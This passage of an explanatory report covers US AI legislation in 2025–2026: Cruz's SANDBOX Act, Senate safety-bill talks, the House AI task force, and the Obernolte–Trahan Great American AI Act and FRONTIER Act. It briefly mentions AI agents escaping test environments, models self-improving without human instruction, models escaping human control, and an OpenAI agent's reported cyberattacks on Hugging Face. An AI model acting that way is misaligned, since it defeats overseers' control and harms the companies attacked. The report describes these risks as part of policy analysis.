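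Cruz answered that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". He pointed out that judges already apply consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to AI. His answer is fair for statutes and private lawsuits, but it does not address Venzke's point about regulations, because a waiver is meant to exempt one company from a rule that its competitors must obey.

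The waivers are also unusually long, since a company could operate under one for ten years. Sophie Tomlinson of the Datasphere Initiative, a research group that works on data governance, said most sandboxes run for six months to a year. Regulators can learn a good deal in that time, and a ten-year waiver is hard to describe as a test.

One industry lobbyist liked the bill but doubted that OSTP had enough authority to run the program, and preferred that each agency run its own sandbox. The lobbyist also said that AI developers, as distinct from companies that use AI in their products, worried more about state laws.

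The SANDBOX Act applies only to federal rules, so a company with a waiver would still have to obey state law. The CHRO Association's *SANDBOX Act proposed to advance AI innovation* makes this point to the association's members, who are corporate human resources chiefs. The bill would also have OSTP share information with state sandboxes and accept joint applications with them. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* describes the SANDBOX Act, along with a separate bill on civil immunity, as a moratorium that would block state AI laws, but nothing in its text supports that reading. Cruz still wanted a moratorium and said that September, "I still think we'll get there", but he did not put one in this bill.

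### What happened to the bill

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act alone, and the Senate referred it the same day to the Commerce Committee, which he chairs. The American Institute of Physics' page on the bill showed no cosponsors and no further action as of June 2026. Congress Docket's *SANDBOX Act* page also listed nothing after the referral. There is no sign that the committee ever marked up the bill, although Cruz could have scheduled a markup himself.

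The bill-tracking service LegiPlex listed no House companion to Cruz's bill in September 2025, and none is known to have followed. Without a companion or Senate passage, Energy and Commerce had no bill to vote on. The committee could have discussed the idea at a hearing, but no such hearing is known. A House version would probably have gone first to the Science Committee, which oversees OSTP, though many of the rules at stake belong to agencies under Energy and Commerce.

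Guthrie gave the general idea some support but did not endorse Cruz's bill. In March 2026 he backed the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), in which the White House asked Congress to create sandboxes for AI.

Cruz's committee and Guthrie's cooperated on another of Cruz's bills, the Take It Down Act. It covers intimate images published without consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025. Energy and Commerce approved it 49–1 on 8 April, the House passed it 409–2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

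The Take It Down Act had a Democratic cosponsor in Klobuchar and a bipartisan House companion led by María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat. It addressed a harm that few lawmakers wanted to defend and mostly avoided the dispute over state AI laws. The SANDBOX Act also left state laws alone, but Cruz introduced it without a cosponsor, it had no known House companion, and consumer and civil liberties groups opposed it. Energy and Commerce approved the Take It Down Act five weeks before it debated the moratorium, so the same members backed a narrow AI bill together but split along party lines over preemption.

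### Senate Commerce in 2026

In 2026 Cruz worked more on rules for AI companies. In April he and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed the CHATBOT Act. It would require companies to offer family accounts that let parents control their children's use of chatbots, and would ban targeted advertising to minors, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

By September, Cruz had joined Thune, now the majority leader, and Klobuchar in talks on a safety bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that, according to aides, the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through Senate Commerce in 2024. Cruz had attacked the 2024 package that included the earlier bill as heavy-handed.

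The new draft went further than the 2024 bill, which relied on reports, risk assessments and certification. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account sourced to two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

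The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Cruz said publicly that he was working with the other two on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, though he may not have accepted every reported term. Even so, his position had changed a lot since the SANDBOX Act, under which the government would have removed rules for AI companies one at a time. He remained firm on preemption, saying in the fall that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

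On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. But a day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described new disputes over how far the bill should go. One was over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz said he would like a role for "independent judges", which could mean private auditors.

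The negotiators also had little help from Republican leaders outside the Senate. Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and Speaker Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Cruz had already canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By 29 September the talks had stopped, and he and Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the post-election session (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

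Cantwell was not part of the talks, although she had given feedback earlier. On 7 October she released her own six-point framework, without bill text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set safety standards for the most advanced models, including open-source ones. The standards would address loss of human control and AI agents that escape their test environments. Government and outside experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks to the public and report serious incidents, including any in which a model unsafely improved itself or other models without human instruction.

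Earlier in the year Cantwell had cosponsored a bill by Young that would have had NIST write only voluntary testing standards. Her framework would make testing compulsory, but she had not yet decided how to enforce it. A committee aide said the penalties could be civil or criminal. The framework also covered children's use of AI and "consequential decisions", her 2024 privacy bill's term for decisions on matters such as jobs and housing.

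By October, Cruz, Klobuchar and Cantwell all wanted someone outside the company to examine the most dangerous models. They disagreed more about preemption. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and she had rejected the "light-touch" approach that Cruz's 2025 framework recommended.

### The proposed select committee

Some Democrats wanted a new body to take on part of this work. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee on AI on the day the talks stalled (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a similar request. According to his office's summary of a letter, he wanted the committee to hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, elections and energy use.

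John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea again after the Democrats' election victory. In a letter of 19 November, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen for a "day-one plan" on AI from the next majority leader. He wanted support for outside testing of models, rules to hold companies accountable, and consideration of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He also suggested a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with the technology.

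Cruz objected that a select committee would take work from the standing committees. Senate Commerce would probably lose the most. Hickenlooper, a member of Senate Commerce, wrote that the panel could "complement" the existing committees, but he did not say whether it could write and approve bills. If it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, it would resemble the House task force of 2024, and Senate Commerce would keep its markups. Cruz's objection would be stronger if the Senate let the panel send bills to the floor, as the Select Committee on Intelligence can.

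## What did the House AI task force recommend, and what did Energy and Commerce do with it?

In December 2024 the task force advised Congress to legislate on AI in small steps, leave most regulation to existing agencies, and study state laws before deciding whether to override them. Five months later Energy and Commerce approved the moratorium instead. In 2026 two of the committee's members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, wrote a bill with federal safety rules and much narrower preemption. Guthrie would not say when the committee might vote on it.

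### Who served on the task force

Johnson and Jeffries each appointed 12 members to the task force from the committees that deal with AI, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). Five of the 24 also sat on Energy and Commerce at the time: Republicans Obernolte, Neal Dunn and Kat Cammack, and Democrats Anna Eshoo and Yvette Clarke. Eshoo was the senior Democrat on the committee's Health subcommittee, as the California Hospital Association noted. Lieu did not sit on Energy and Commerce, while Trahan sat on it but was never on the task force.

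Task force members Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee joined Energy and Commerce in 2025, which put Ocasio-Cortez and Obernolte on opposite sides of the moratorium debate.

The task force held roundtables and consulted the standing committees and more than 100 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024) quotes Lieu calling the result "only the first step."

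### What the report advised

Perleoni's *Bipartisan House Working Group Releases AI Report* counts 66 findings and 89 recommendations in the task force's report. The law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* counts 85 recommendations across 15 subjects.

The task force followed seven principles. It wanted lawmakers to ask first whether a problem raised by AI was new or already covered by existing law. It also wanted Congress to promote innovation, protect people from harm, help the government use AI, rely on each industry's regulators, proceed incrementally and keep people at the center of policy.

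On preemption, the task force described the options without choosing one. It explained that Congress could set a floor or a ceiling and could override some state laws but not others, and that it would need precise definitions. It recommended only that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in each sector.

The moratorium went well beyond what the task force recommended. Energy and Commerce did not wait for a study, and the moratorium's broad definitions did not single out particular kinds of state law. Guthrie had said the language came from Obernolte and members of the task force, but the task force's report supports only the point that Congress can preempt state law.

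On other subjects within the committee's reach, the advice was also modest:

- **Privacy:** The task force wanted privacy laws to apply to all technologies, and asked Congress to explore ways of giving researchers and companies access to data while protecting privacy. It did not endorse the American Privacy Rights Act, which had collapsed six months earlier.
- **Health care:** It favored safe and transparent medical AI, more research, standards for deciding who is liable when a system contributes to an injury, and suitable ways for insurers to pay for AI tools.
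- **Energy:** It asked for better tracking of data centers' electricity use, and said the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should bear most of its cost.

The House later passed a bill close to the task force's energy advice. The bill, passed on 16 September 2026, would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, the Associated Press reported. Electricity regulation falls under Energy and Commerce, but the bill's sponsors may not have taken the idea from the report, since rising household bills had made it popular by then.

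### Lieu and Obernolte's bill

The clearest documented successor to the report is the American Leadership in AI Act, which Lieu and Obernolte introduced on 27 April 2026. It combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many of which other House members had already introduced. In *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), the two men called the bill "grounded in" the task force's work.

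The bill would promote voluntary standards and testing, give more researchers access to shared computing resources, and update how federal agencies buy and manage AI. It would also fund education and training, increase penalties for AI-enabled fraud and impersonation, protect whistleblowers, and give victims of deepfakes stronger legal remedies. It stayed close to the report in that its stated aims do not include overriding state laws or making developers submit to safety audits.

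### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte also wanted a bill that would preempt state AI laws, and he spent months looking for a Democrat to support one, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He eventually persuaded Trahan. She wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June with Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. Of the six, only Obernolte and Franklin had served on the task force. Obernolte, Trahan, Houchin and Peters sat on Energy and Commerce, but Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that neither Obernolte nor Trahan held a leadership post there. They therefore could not schedule a markup.

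For three years, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI. For example, an employer that screens applicants with a chatbot would still have to follow state rules on hiring software, but a state could not tell the chatbot's developer how to train the model.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had written for the most advanced models. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and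 preempting it.

In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire licensed outside organizations to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the AI Safety Institute, would license those organizations and receive $100 million a year. CAISI's oversight authority and the limit on the states would both end after three years unless Congress acted.

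This was a much more balanced exchange than the moratorium. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that many state efforts reflected "serious work", but that AI's risks crossed state lines.

Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling and prevent states from responding to new harms. The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", which it feared would expose trade secrets.

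The House Democratic commission on AI, which Lieu led with Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, also rejected the draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Foushee had also served on the task force. The commission opposed Obernolte's draft less than six weeks after he and Lieu had introduced a bill together.

The commission was preparing policies for a possible Democratic majority, so its members had a reason to wait for a better deal. The Miami Herald described a wider division between Democrats who, like Trahan, preferred compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Lieu is hard to place in either group because he also worked with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on an AI "kill switch" bill.

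### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They dropped the education and workforce programs and rewrote the safety rules for advanced models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort companies into three tiers. A company enters the first by training, or starting to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The higher tiers depend on the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

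| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | All of the above; publish a risk framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above; hire an independent verification organization |

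Suppose a company has earned $300 million over the past three years, spent $4 billion on AI development and trained one model above the computing threshold. It would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. It would also have to register with the Commerce Department and send it regular summaries of the risks from the company's internal use of its models. If a hacker copied the model, the company would have 72 hours to report the theft.

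Under the June draft, this company would have been exempt from the framework and audit requirements because its revenue was below $500 million a year. The new bill would cover it because of its spending, but a company must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory with $4 billion in spending and almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or an audit, however capable its unreleased models were.

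The thresholds could also become outdated. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise them but not lower them. If better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law might not cover some of those models, and only Congress could change it to include them.

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. A developer could pass the audit with a weak framework because it writes its own, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements.

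The independent verification organization would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's precautions were good enough, and would report to the government at least every six months. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test leaves a lot to judgment, since a developer that predicts enormous benefits could use it to justify considerable danger.

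Developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, which might tempt a verifier to please its client. To counter this, the bill would have the Under Secretary license verifiers. The Under Secretary could revoke the license of a verifier whose clients' models proved unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year to Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce on whether the verifiers were independent.

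The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping human control.

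A verifier that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

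Lawmakers added this power between June and July. Zweifel-Keegan had noted that the June draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a model's release.

**Preemption.** The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It targets the same California, New York and Illinois safety laws. States could keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules on how people use AI, and rules for their own purchases. California's law on training data summaries would probably survive, since it does not concern catastrophic risk.

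The new clause covers fewer subjects than the June version, but the summary from Trahan's office mentions no expiry date. State attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law, but would have to defer to the US attorney general if he or she sued over the same violations.

The revision won over some critics. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. Peters credited researchers and advocates who had commented on the June draft, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

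### How much came from the report

The June draft addressed some of the task force's interests, including AI education, workforce research, testbeds and technical standards. Some of these ideas had also appeared in other bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft included text from the Future of AI Innovation Act, an earlier version of which Senate Commerce had approved in 2024.

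But Obernolte and Trahan left out two subjects that were prominent in the report, copyright in AI training and discrimination by AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan was not surprised that they left out discrimination, because Republicans had come to reject rules on AI bias. He also expected the draft to omit children's safety, which Energy and Commerce was already handling in a separate package.

The FRONTIER Act draws less on the report. The task force found little evidence that Congress should restrict models that anyone can download, and preferred to keep monitoring the risks. It did not propose compulsory audits, licensed verifiers or emergency orders. The bill's sponsors drew much more on laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the bill would preempt. All three states' laws already covered transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois had added outside audits shortly before the June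 draft appeared.

The bill also doesn't fit easily with the White House framework's opposition to a new AI regulator, which Guthrie had endorsed. The Under Secretary would write binding rules for AI companies, though the bill's sponsors could answer that the official would work inside an existing department.

### Waiting for Guthrie

Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked to Guthrie rather than Obernolte for an AI bill, but in September Guthrie declined to set a date for a vote.

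On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had served on the task force, led a letter asking House leaders to act immediately. They cited cyberattacks by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Six of the ten signers were former task force members, including Obernolte and Lieu. The two still disagreed about preemption, but both wanted the House to act, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

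The signers said House committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared committee that summer and none of those had reached the floor.

The election then strengthened the Democrats' position. On 19 November, Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would turn the federal ceiling on state safety rules into a floor, letting states keep stronger laws. Members also released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Trahan's revisions would meet Carson's main objection to the June draft, but they would also remove much of Republicans' reason to support the bill, which Obernolte had presented in July as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Democratic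 House.
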